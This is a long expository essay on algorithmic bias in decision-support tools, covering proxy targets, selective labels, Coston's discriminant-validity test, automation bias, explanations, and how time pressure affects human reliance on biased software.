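The same approach can expose a second fault. All else being equal, the score predicted longer survival on the waiting list for patients with cancer than for patients without it. As a result, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. The developers had used separate models for the two groups, based on different data, so the contradiction was hard to see in either model alone. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, used the case to argue for more transparency.

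NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022, which corrected the bias against cancer patients but left the five-year limit in place. During a later review of the scheme, patient groups asked for the weight given to age to be reconsidered and for the calculation to be peer reviewed and shared (PSC Support, *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response*, 2025). The committee has now finished its work, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* names Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 letter on implausible output, as one of two people who will lead the implementation.

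Follow-up studies found that the scheme saves more lives than the system it replaced, and Olive McGowan, the chief nurse of NHS Blood and Transplant, told BBC News that the priority must be to prevent deaths on the waiting list. If the purpose is to prevent those deaths, a ranking that favours older patients may be right. But urgency and benefit are different concepts, and testing the score's accuracy cannot settle which one it should measure.

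### Targets chosen because the data were at hand

Other medical researchers have also let the available data determine the target. *Burying the Lead*, by Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, examines ten papers from 2023 and 2024 about clinical tools that analyse the free text in patients' records. In three of them, the model's target did not match the clinical goal.

One team wanted to recommend the best treatment for each patient with lower back pain. Its data showed which treatment each patient had been referred to, but not whether the treatment worked, so the team trained its model to predict referrals. A second team wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by a hospital's official criteria. Relabelling the records would have taken too much time, so it trained its model on past decisions, which didn't always follow those criteria. A third team wanted to detect depression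 earlier in cancer patients, but it knew only which patients had been diagnosed with depression.

All three teams discussed the problem in their papers but carried on because the data could still serve another goal, such as automating a process or finding out whether an extra source of data improves accuracy. A team can measure that improvement even with a wrong label, as long as it uses the same label for both versions of the model.

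The papers' short descriptions of the tools obscured the problem. For example, the abstract of the back-pain paper concludes that the extra text made models more accurate at "suggesting optimal treatments", although the team had no data on which treatments were optimal. A hospital manager who read only the abstract could easily be misled. Ten papers on one type of tool are too few to show how common the problem is. Kernahan and colleagues also could not rule out hidden problems in the other seven, because they lacked full access to the data.

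### Labels that record what staff suspected

In a test of the depression tool, a model that copied the doctors' oversights would get a better result than one that corrected them. Patients whose depression the doctors had missed appeared in the data as "not depressed", so if the model correctly flagged one of them, the test would count it as a false alarm. If doctors missed depression more often in one group, such as patients who speak another language, the model would learn to miss it there too.

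Alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can have a similar problem. Suppose a hospital's label for sepsis is a doctor's diagnosis, and the model's inputs include antibiotic orders. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order antibiotics first and record the diagnosis later. The model can then predict the diagnosis from the order and score very well in a test without giving the doctor any new information. It would be least useful for patients whose symptoms the doctor had not recognised.

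The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alert from the health-records company Epic, did badly in an independent evaluation. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Wong and colleagues in which the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital. The model did better than chance, since choosing 18% of patients at random would have missed about 82% of those with sepsis.

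These figures show why hospitals should test a model on their own patients, though not how much of the failure came from the label or the inputs. Liu, Raji and colleagues warn that users often can't rely on a vendor's performance figures, because developers usually build a model for a population or setting different from the user's.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Selective labels can make a model look much better than it is. A bank, for instance, never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid a loan.

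Suppose judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants and detain the other 400. Among those released, a model rates 100 as dangerous, and police later arrest 50 of them. It rates the other 500 as safe, and police arrest 70 of them. The model was right about 480 of the 600 people (50 + 430), so its measured accuracy is 80%.

But the model also rated all 400 detained defendants as dangerous. Its accuracy across all 1,000 defendants could be anywhere from 48%, if police would have arrested none of those 400 after release, to 88%, if police would have arrested all of them. The test cannot distinguish these cases because it leaves out the detained defendants.

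Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, work out what such data can still show. They look for cases where another model would be more accurate for each of two groups without being less fair. In their main result, accuracy is the share of correct decisions, and a model is fairer if the shares it selects from the two groups are more similar.

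They prove that one can sometimes find a better model without assuming anything about how the judges chose. Suppose judges release 90% of a certain type of defendant, and police arrest 10% of those released. Even if police would have arrested all the detained ones too, the total would be only 19%. A model that rates this type as dangerous is therefore wrong about most of them, whatever the missing outcomes are. If both groups include such defendants, changing the rating for an equal share of each group would improve accuracy in both and leave the difference between them unchanged.

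The alternative is to assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the judge's decision is unrelated to the risk, so the released defendants can represent the detained ones. If judges release a quarter of the people with a certain record, each person released counts four times. This allows a full comparison of accuracy and fairness, but the assumption is strong because judges see things that are not in the data, such as how a defendant behaves in court. The method also fails for any type of defendant whom judges always detain.

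Liu and colleagues describe their paper as preliminary and are still preparing applications to real data. Neither method can correct a bad label, so a court would still learn about arrests rather than crimes.

### Coston's test

Coston proposes a test that doesn't require the true outcome. It checks whether a score predicts acceptable outcomes better than it predicts something it should not be measuring, such as race. This makes it a test of discriminant validity. It has five steps:

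1. Choose one or more acceptable stand-ins for the construct, which Coston calls *permissible proxies*, and an *impermissible proxy* that the score should not be measuring. For a law school that wants to predict success, the first could be grades and the second could be race. For a test of depression, the impermissible proxy could be anxiety.

2. Recalibrate the score separately for each of these outcomes, using records set aside for the purpose. If *s* is the score, the usual method converts it into a probability

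 p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs))

 where *a* and *b* are the numbers that best fit that outcome. The same score now gives each student one probability of good grades and another of being white.

3. Using different records, calculate the *loss* for each person and outcome, which measures how far the probability was from what the record shows. One choice is the squared difference between the probability and 1 or 0.

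4. Compare the losses. With one permissible proxy, subtract its loss from the impermissible proxy's loss for each person, and test whether the differences tend to be positive. With several, rank the losses within each person, and test whether the impermissible proxy tends to rank worse than it would by chance.

5. Pass the score if it predicts the permissible proxies better by a statistically significant margin. Otherwise, treat the result as inconclusive.

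The fifth step makes the test hard to pass by design. The test limits the risk, usually to 5%, of passing a score that predicts the impermissible proxy just as well, but it doesn't limit the risk of failing a sound score. A score may fail only because the sample was too small.

To pass the test, the score has to predict the permissible proxies better than it predicts race. It can pass even if it is correlated with race. Race may be correlated with success at law school because of unequal opportunities earlier in life, in which case even a valid score would predict race to some extent.

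Coston tried the test on a simple model that uses students' law school admission test results and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year law grades will be above the median. Its scores had a correlation of 0.22 with those grades, 0.39 with race (recorded only as white or non-white) and almost zero with gender. The model therefore showed discriminant validity for gender but not for race. For 91% of students, race was predicted better than first-year grades, final grades or passing the bar exam.

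An ordinary test would have checked the model only against the first-year grades it was trained to predict. Its AU-ROC for those grades was 0.63, so it would have looked weak but harmless. The test would have missed that the model's output predicted race much better, with an AU-ROC of 0.89.

Coston also tested a model whose training discouraged it from keeping information about race. The model's correlation with race fell to 0.10 and with first-year grades to 0.16. It did not pass for race either.

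The results for race need caution because 93% of the people in the data were white, and earlier processing had removed some records, particularly those of non-white applicants. Even a score that contained no information about race or grades would count as predicting race better than grades for 93% of students. Recalibration would give everyone a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades, so the squared error for race would be only 0.005 for each white student, while the squared error for grades would be 0.25 for everyone.

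Coston recalibrates the scores partly to remove the effect of how common each outcome is, but this calculation suggests that some of that effect remains. The remaining effect could explain why even the model with a weak correlation with race failed. The evidence against the ordinary model is stronger, because AU-ROC does not depend on how common an outcome is.

Coston then tested COMPAS, with a new arrest within two years as the permissible proxy. The score did not pass for race or for being under 25. It missed narrowly for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a limit of 0.025. A pass would have proved little, because the label was arrest and the data exclude defendants who stayed in jail.

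If a score keeps failing despite plenty of data, Coston advises developers to reconsider what they are trying to predict. Adjusting the model until it passes would defeat the purpose of the test, because some version will eventually pass by luck.

### Other outcomes and outside data

Developers who have several recorded outcomes can also compare the scores with each one. Obermeyer and colleagues used this check to show that the health-cost algorithm predicted bills well but understated the illness of Black patients. The check is weaker if the outcomes share a fault, as new arrests and new convictions do, because both usually depend on the police finding out about a crime.

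Data that someone else collected for another purpose are less likely to share the fault. Surveys of crime victims can include crimes that nobody reported, so researchers can use them to check whether police records understate crime more in some places or groups than in others. Lum and Isaac similarly compared drug arrests in Oakland with estimates based on a health survey. Anonymous surveys can reveal a skew in the labels, but they can't correct any particular person's label. Victim surveys also don't help much with crimes such as drug possession, which have no victim to interview.

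An organisation can collect its own independent data by checking people at random, as Rotterdam did. Random checks include people the model would never have flagged, which removes the problem of selective labels. But they also require investigating many people for no particular reason, and investigators still have to distinguish mistakes from fraud.

### Asking the people concerned

A program's inputs can also misrepresent people. Elstner and Potthast (2026), in *Representation Fidelity*, propose checking them against what people write about themselves. Their example is a bank that asks loan applicants how long they have been in their current job. Even if the answer is useful for most applicants, it disadvantages anyone who has recently changed jobs. An applicant might explain in their own account that the new job is permanent and better paid, and an auditor could then see what the form left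 out.

The German care allowance shows how such a gap can affect a whole group. Eligibility depends on a form that rates people's independence in daily activities, such as washing and moving around, on a four-point scale. According to Elstner and Potthast, the form does not adequately capture conditions that come and go. No answer is accurate for someone who can wash without help one week but not the next.

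Auditors would use the descriptions only to check the inputs, not to make the decision, so applicants would have less reason to exaggerate. The method is still at an early stage. Elstner and Potthast compared 90 pairs of credit records and self-descriptions by hand to identify the types of mismatch, then built a collection of 30,000 synthetic descriptions for testing automatic methods. These are based on German credit records from the 1970s. They can help show whether a method detects mismatches, but not what real applicants would say is missing from their files.

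The method also examines one person at a time. To find a skew, auditors would have to know who belongs to each group and check whether the mismatches are more common or more harmful in one of them.

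## Why do the people who use the system not notice?

The people who use a decision-support system see one case at a time, but a bias against a group only shows up when someone compares many cases from that group with many from another.

Suppose software advises a welfare office on applications for a grant. It wrongly refuses 10% of the eligible applicants in group A and 20% of those in group B. A caseworker wants to tell these two rates apart reliably. By the usual standard, her test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time if the rates are equal, and should detect a difference of this size 80% of the time. The number of eligible applicants she needs from each group is roughly

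n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

If she sees four eligible applicants from group B a day, she will need about 50 working days to collect 200 cases. She will also need a written tally, because her weekly impressions will mislead her. In a week with 20 eligible applicants from each group, there is about a one in four chance that she will see at least as many wrong refusals in group A as in group B.

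She also has to know which refusals were wrong, and users rarely find out. Sometimes the people a score leaves out never reach the user. Nurses who run a care programme for patients with high scores meet only the patients who got in, so they can't compare them with equally ill patients who didn't.

The office as a whole is better placed to notice the bias than any one caseworker, because fifty caseworkers with the same workload would see 200 eligible members of group B in a single day. Finding out which refusals were wrong would take longer.

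### When trust is reasonable

People have good reason to follow software that is usually right, but those with automation bias trust it more than it deserves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, in which people trust a system too little because they have seen it make mistakes. Researchers call it a *commission error* when someone acts on a wrong recommendation without taking account of information that contradicts it.

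Whether a user is being reasonable when she follows the software depends on what she knows. Suppose the software is right about 95% of applicants in group A and 80% in group B, and four-fifths of the applicants belong to group A. It is then right 92% of the time overall. A caseworker who would be right 85% of the time in both groups on her own is being reasonable if she follows it knowing only the overall figure. But her error rate will fall from 15% to 5% for group A and rise from 15% to 20% for group B.

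The user here defers to the software without any lapse of attention, so telling her to concentrate harder would not help. It would be automation bias if she approved the refusal without reading a letter in the applicant's file that contradicted the recommendation. Both kinds of deference pass the software's skew on to the applicants, and researchers can't always distinguish them in experiments.

### Biased advice about job applicants

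Employers often treat human review as a safeguard against biased software. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 estimate that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. They tested this safeguard with 528 US residents, who made 1,526 usable sets of choices.

Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. Their names and their memberships of student and heritage societies signalled their race. For these four, the researchers had selected work histories that other people rated as about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so the researchers could discard the answers of anyone who picked him. With three places for four good candidates, participants had to choose more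 people of one race than of the other.

Each participant did this once without advice and then three times with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system. One set was neutral, one moderately biased and one completely one-sided. For the moderate bias, the researchers used the rates at which three real language models had preferred white candidates in a simulation, or reversed those rates. They didn't tell participants that the study was about bias.

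These are the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner:

| Advice | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants' chance of choosing mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards the others | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates recommended | 100% | 90% |
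| No white candidates recommended | 0% | 9% |

Participants also followed the advice for low-status jobs, such as housekeeper or usher, although a few comparisons involving moderate bias were not statistically significant.

The four good candidates were equally qualified, so the résumés gave participants no reason to reject the advice, and using it to break a tie was arguably reasonable. Each participant also saw only one moderately biased set of recommendations and one completely biased set, far too few to establish a pattern. The experiment is therefore better evidence that human review can leave bias almost unchanged than that the reviewers were careless.

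Some participants followed advice they considered poor. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates for high-status jobs when the advice favoured only non-white candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, though most participants had little or none.

Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people can't adequately identify the traces of AI bias in their own decisions. This goes slightly beyond the experiment, which measured participants' choices and their opinions of the advice, but not whether they noticed its racial pattern.

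### Do explanations reveal the bias?

Some systems show users which facts about a person most influenced a score. A user who sees that the software counted being a woman against an applicant can object without waiting for 200 cases. It is less clear what the user will do if the software counted the applicant's university against her instead.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared these two situations. They took real loan records from the lending website Prosper and gave each borrower an invented gender, assigned so that women repaid on time less often than men. One set of models used gender as an input. Another used an invented university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

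In the first round, each of 350 participants judged ten applicants with the help of a model's predictions. The model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. Some participants also saw a bar chart showing how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction.

The chart lowered participants' rating of the model's fairness by 0.89 on a five-point scale when the model used gender, but made no significant difference when the model used university. In the university case, participants saw the evidence but did not connect it with gender.

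The chart made decisions less equal in both cases. Seeing it lowered participants' acceptance rate for women by 13 percentage points when the model used gender and by 7 when it used university, but didn't significantly change their acceptance rate for men. So even the people who recognised the unfairness tended to go along with it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that an explanation can help people rationalise a biased prediction they might otherwise have challenged. Some comments support this, such as one participant's remark that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

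Participants' measured accuracy rose slightly when they saw the charts, by about 4 points for gender and 2 for university. The researchers had built the bias into the outcomes as well as the models, so copying the bias counted as correct. An employer that judged the charts by accuracy alone would have kept them.

Before a second round of ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the model favoured men. They also told some participants in the university version which universities were women's colleges. Among people who had the chart, this full disclosure lowered the fairness rating and raised the acceptance of women by 10 points. This mostly undid the harm the chart had done, but their decisions were still not significantly more equal than those of people who had seen neither a chart nor a disclosure.

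One participant who had heard about the bias, but not about the colleges, thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to tell from the charts whether that mattered. Another trusted the system anyway, reasoning that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Still, in every version the participants' decisions were more equal than the model's predictions, so human review removed some of the bias.

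Recognising unfairness can also lead people to override the wrong recommendations. Schoeffer and colleagues, whom Goyal and colleagues cite, found that explanations mentioning a protected characteristic made people think a system less fair. People overrode the system's recommendations more often when they rated it less fair, including in cases where overriding made the decisions less fair.

Most of these participants knew little about lending. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested professionals on their own subject in a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. According to the trade publication McKnight's Senior Living, they gave 457 clinicians nine short case histories of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases came without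 any AI prediction, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. Three came with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) describes a study that randomly assigned clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states to see AI predictions with or without explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased model caused a "serious decline in performance", and the explanations did not help clinicians recover from it.

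Those explanations clearly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Thin bones are common in old age, so bone density could be a proxy for age, much as a women's college was for gender. Clinicians presumably know that thin bones don't cause pneumonia, but seeing that the model relied on irrelevant information was not enough to make them discount its output.

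Explanations of this kind also don't reveal proxy targets, because a chart of influential inputs shows what moved the score but not what the score predicts. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied gave patients a "risk score" that predicted how much their care would cost. A chart could have listed sensible medical facts behind a patient's score without revealing that it was a prediction of cost.

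Researchers have rarely tested whether users notice a flawed target. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments on how people use predictions and found that only a small fraction examined problems with the label. Experiments usually count a participant's decision as correct if it matches the recorded outcome, so someone who rejected a low cost-based score because the patient was obviously ill could be marked wrong.

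### Bias that outlasts the software

A user might still notice the bias if the software's recommendations kept clashing with her own judgement. She is less likely to notice it if her judgement gradually comes to resemble the software's.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments with a simulated medical task. Some participants classified cases with help from a biased AI system, and others without it. The biased advice influenced the decisions of those who received it. When they later did the task alone, they made the same errors as the system.

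*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a follow-up paper, explains that participants had to sort images into two classes by clear criteria, and could do this well without help. The system's errors were also noticeable. Participants could easily have ignored its bad suggestions, so a lack of information does not explain why they copied them.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a similar effect in experiments with 1,401 participants. People who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves, and were often unaware of how much the systems had influenced them. The experiments covered several kinds of judgement and several algorithms, including a widely used text-to-image generator.

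Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) studied bidding in rental housing markets. According to Goyal and colleagues, explanations led participants to make more unfair decisions, and the effect continued after the researchers removed the predictions and explanations.

There is less evidence from real workplaces. The follow-up paper describes a case study in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues, who reported the case, believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria and adopted them. This was one group, and the laboratory studies involved short tasks that participants had no stake in, so nobody knows how long such effects last among experienced staff.

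An office that suspects its software of bias might switch it off for a month and compare the decisions. If staff had absorbed the bias and it lasted, they would go on making similar decisions, and the office might conclude that the software had made no difference. To avoid this mistake, the office would need a comparison with staff who had never used the software, or with decisions from before it arrived. The decisions staff made during that month could also become the labels for the next model.

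### The call workers of Allegheny County

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than the participants in most of these experiments. Call workers there take reports of suspected abuse or neglect and use a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide whether the agency should investigate. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a survey by the American Civil Liberties Union found in 2021 that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare.

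The software had computed some of the tool's scores incorrectly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used these errors to test whether workers simply followed the scores. The workers overrode many of the faulty ones.

The summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* adds that after the tool came into use, a larger share of the families whom workers selected for investigation went on to receive services. This suggests that workers chose better with the tool than they had before, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Child-welfare staff help decide which families receive services, so the outcome is not an independent measure of whether a child was in danger.

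A skewed target can also be harder to notice than a miscalculated score. If a family with a long record of serious reports gets a low score, a worker can see from that one case that something is wrong. A skewed target can make scores slightly too high for one group, and each of those scores may look plausible.

A later study by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) bears more directly on skew. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* summarises it as finding that decisions based on the tool alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias, but did not eliminate it, by overriding erroneous decisions.

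Most obviously, the call workers had information that the software lacked. Guerdan and colleagues note that social workers can weigh what a caller tells them over the phone, while a model has only the records. If a caller is repeating gossip, or describes a child in immediate danger, the worker has a specific reason to depart from the score. Participants in the loan experiment saw only a few facts, all of which the model also had. In the hiring experiment, the résumés gave participants no reason to prefer one good candidate to another.

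Information can't be the whole explanation, because Vicente and Matute's participants also had everything they needed to catch the errors. Unlike them, the call workers did the job every day, could get to know where the tool tended to go wrong, and were deciding about real children. They also had the authority to depart from the score, and used it. The Allegheny studies followed an agency at work and did not vary these conditions one at a time, so they can't show which mattered most.

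Workers could have reduced the gap without noticing a racial pattern in the scores. Suppose the scores alone would lead to investigations of 60% of Black children and 44% of white children, and the workers' own judgement would lead to 50% for both. If workers follow the score in a random half of cases and their own judgement in the rest, the rates become 55% and 47%. The gap falls from 16 points to 8 without anyone comparing the two groups.

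A score can also reduce workers' bias. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to an algorithm's risk scores reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. The paper suggests that the score may have displaced a stereotype by prompting workers to compare a low-scoring Black child with other low-scoring children. Workers at the agency told the researchers that they wanted greater equality, so the result may not apply to staff with other beliefs or training. The study also used the score to identify low-risk children. If the score understated or overstated the risk for one group, the disparity among low-scoring children would be harder to interpret.

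In both cases, combining two judgements helped because they did not share all their errors. Workers would share more of the software's errors if they relied on the same records or had learned to judge cases the way it does.

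## What does a short decision time add?

The call workers in Allegheny County could correct a faulty score partly because they had time to listen to the caller. Many users have less time. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) notes that judges often have to decide in under a minute.

A short decision time can widen the gap between groups even if the software stays the same. Suppose again that a welfare office's software wrongly refuses 10% of eligible applicants in group A and 20% of those in group B. If staff catch half of the wrong refusals in each group, 5% of eligible applicants in A and 10% in B are denied a grant. If staff only have time to catch a fifth, 8% and 16% are denied, so the gap grows from 5 percentage points to 8.

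### How haste can increase reliance

A hurried user looks at less information. If a caseworker has two minutes per applicant and the letters in a file take five minutes to read, she will decide without reading them. She then has little information beyond the software's inputs, so she can't correct for anything they leave out. Stress can also make her miss what is on the screen. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) cites research that links time pressure to lower vigilance and poorer working memory.

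*Anchoring* can affect even a user who has read everything. People who see a number first tend to start from it and adjust, and they stop when they reach an answer that seems plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so people in a hurry may stop sooner and end up closer to the number. Researchers often describe the result as a weighted average. If *I* is the estimate a user would make alone, *A* is the software's estimate and *F* is her final one, then

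F = (1 − w)I + wA

where *w* is the weight she gives the advice. Suppose the software's scores for need are 10 points too low for group B, and the user's own estimates are right on average. Her final estimates for group B will be 10*w* points too low. A deadline that raises *w* from 0.4 to 0.6 would raise the skew from 4 points to 6.

Sometimes the workload leaves too little time for a real review. A doctor who has to clear 30,000 insurance claims in 150 working hours has 18 seconds for each. She can read a few properly only if she approves the rest in bulk, and *w* is 1 for the claims she approves in bulk.

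The screen can also make it quicker to agree than to disagree. Suppose a caseworker has seven hours for 60 recommendations and needs five minutes to read each case. Accepting takes one click, while rejecting takes ten minutes because she has to write down her reasons. Reading takes five hours, which leaves time for 12 rejections. If she disagrees with 18 recommendations, she has to accept six of them anyway or leave some files unread. She will probably use her 12 rejections on the most obvious errors, and a small skew against one group is rarely obvious in a single case.

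### What happened when researchers varied the time

Rastogi and colleagues asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student and a model's prediction, and the researchers told them the model was 85% accurate. Each participant judged 36 students in four blocks, which allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in random order. For eight students, the researchers reversed a correct prediction to create errors that participants knew enough to catch.

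Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. A line fitted to all four time limits rises by about 15 points between 10 and 25 seconds, but the data are compatible with a rise of anywhere from about 2 to 27 points.

Swaroop and colleagues gave people logic puzzles about prescribing medicines to sick aliens. An AI system recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers measured *overreliance*, or how often participants gave the AI's answer when it wasn't the best one. To create time pressure, they showed a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, though participants could take longer.

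In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between working with timers and without them. When the advice appeared with the puzzle, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, not a significant difference. People who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers disappeared, which may have hidden part of the effect. In the second experiment, each of 316 people had timers throughout or not at all. Overreliance on advice that appeared with the puzzle was 41% without timers and 59% with them.

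Under time pressure, participants with this kind of advice took 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76, but their average score fell only from 77% to 74%. The average score of participants without advice fell from 66% to 51%. Following the advice therefore made more sense when time was short, because people's own answers got worse.

The same can be true when software is biased. In the previous section's example, the software was right for 95% of group A and 80% of group B, and the caseworker was right for 85% of both. If haste lowers her accuracy to 75%, following the software becomes the better choice for both groups, though the error rate for group B will still be four times that for group A.

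### Where time pressure did not increase reliance

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, studied people who answered first, then saw an AI suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers varied the time for each phase separately. Participants were less likely to follow the AI when they had less time for the final decision. According to Swaroop and colleagues, cutting the time before the first answer did not consistently increase reliance either.

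Anchoring could partly explain why this result differs from the others. People in a hurry tend to stay near whatever came first, and in this experiment their own answer came before the advice. But anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because overreliance rose slightly under time pressure when Swaroop's participants also answered before seeing the advice.

The best evidence about experts comes from *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024). The study tested 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years of experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images, they had a 10-second countdown.

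Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. The researchers therefore counted how often a participant who had been on the correct side of 25% moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) with the countdown and the same number without it. With so few reversals, the experiment could have missed a moderate increase. The reversals were more serious with the countdown, when the final estimates were wrong by an average of 28 points instead of 19.

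Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed the same experiment further in *Stuck on Suggestions*. Average reliance on the advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). The increase was statistically significant but is hard to interpret, because the scale counts any change from a participant's first estimate towards the AI's, whatever the reason. Participants' unaided estimates were less accurate with the countdown, so a second look might have changed them more even without advice.

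If the increase is real, it is small compared with the existing reliance. In the weighted average, a score that is 10 points too low for group B would lower the final estimates by 4.8 points without time pressure and by 5.4 with it.

| Experiment | Measure | More time | Less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues, 47 people | Agreement with reversed predictions | 33% | 52% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, first experiment, advice with the puzzle | Overreliance | 51% | 56% |
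| Second experiment, advice with the puzzle | Overreliance | 41% | 59% |
| Second experiment, advice after own answer | Overreliance | 36% | 44% |
| Second experiment, random mix of both and no advice | Overreliance | 50% | 44% |
| Rosbach and colleagues, 28 people | Correct estimates reversed after wrong advice | 7% | 7% |

More recent research has not settled the question. *Stuck on Suggestions* reuses the data from 2024, so it is not a replication. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) measured how long people took to decide but set no time limits. People who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but also more likely to reject the AI's advice when it was right. Extra time may therefore make people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Or people may take longer when they already doubt the advice.

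*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* compares three levels of time pressure. Participants had help from a facial recognition system that was 92.3% accurate on its own, and time pressure made them rely on it more.

Rosbach and colleagues cite experiments that conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely more on a decision aid, including one by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on the aid less when time was short. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats the link between time pressure and greater reliance as established, which this evidence doesn't justify. It describes an experiment that uses the link to test a new measure of reliance. Twenty people have one hour for a coding task and another 20 have four hours, and the measure is expected to give the hurried group higher scores. If it didn't, the researchers would doubt the measure rather than the link.

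### From ordinary errors to hidden bias

These experiments tested ordinary errors, which could affect any case, and did not test whether haste makes people accept a bias against a group. Rastogi and colleagues could have tested this, because their facts about students included parents' education and jobs, which can be proxies for social class, but they did not compare students from different backgrounds.

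A user who accepts more errors will probably also accept more of the errors that fall on one group, but this inference is weaker if nothing in an individual case looks wrong. The reversed predictions in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment contradicted what participants had learned about students. According to its reported accuracy, the model also made its own mistakes on about 7 of the other 28 students. Participants disagreed with the model about only a tenth of those 28, however much time they had, so extra time apparently did little to expose these mistakes. A model trained on a skewed label makes mistakes that are similarly hard to spot, because its predictions fit the facts on the screen. More time might not have helped participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment either, since the good candidates were equally qualified.

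Time pressure can also affect the user's own prejudices. Swaroop and colleagues cite research in which it strengthened implicit racial bias. If a hurried user is more biased than the software, following the software more closely would narrow the gap between groups. The effect of a deadline on fairness therefore depends on how much the user defers to the software and which of the two is more biased.

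### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Doctors at one American health insurer spent far less than 10 seconds per case. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Company documents showed that doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

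All 300,000 denials together took about 100 hours of work. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, according to HealthLeaders, a trade publication. At five minutes per claim, those denials would have taken 5,000 hours.

The average of about a second per claim probably reflects claims approved in batches, rather than a doctor looking at each one for that long. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, as quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. The doctor said that 50 claims took 10 seconds. People in the experiments made hurried judgements about individual cases, but approving a batch as the doctor describes leaves no opportunity to notice an error in any one case, whether or not the error is part of a bias.

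Cigna replied that it uses the technology to check the coding of standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster, according to The Hospitalist, a medical publication. If so, the billing code is a proxy for whether a patient needed the care. This may work well for most claims, but a patient with an unusual medical reason for a test would need someone to open the file.

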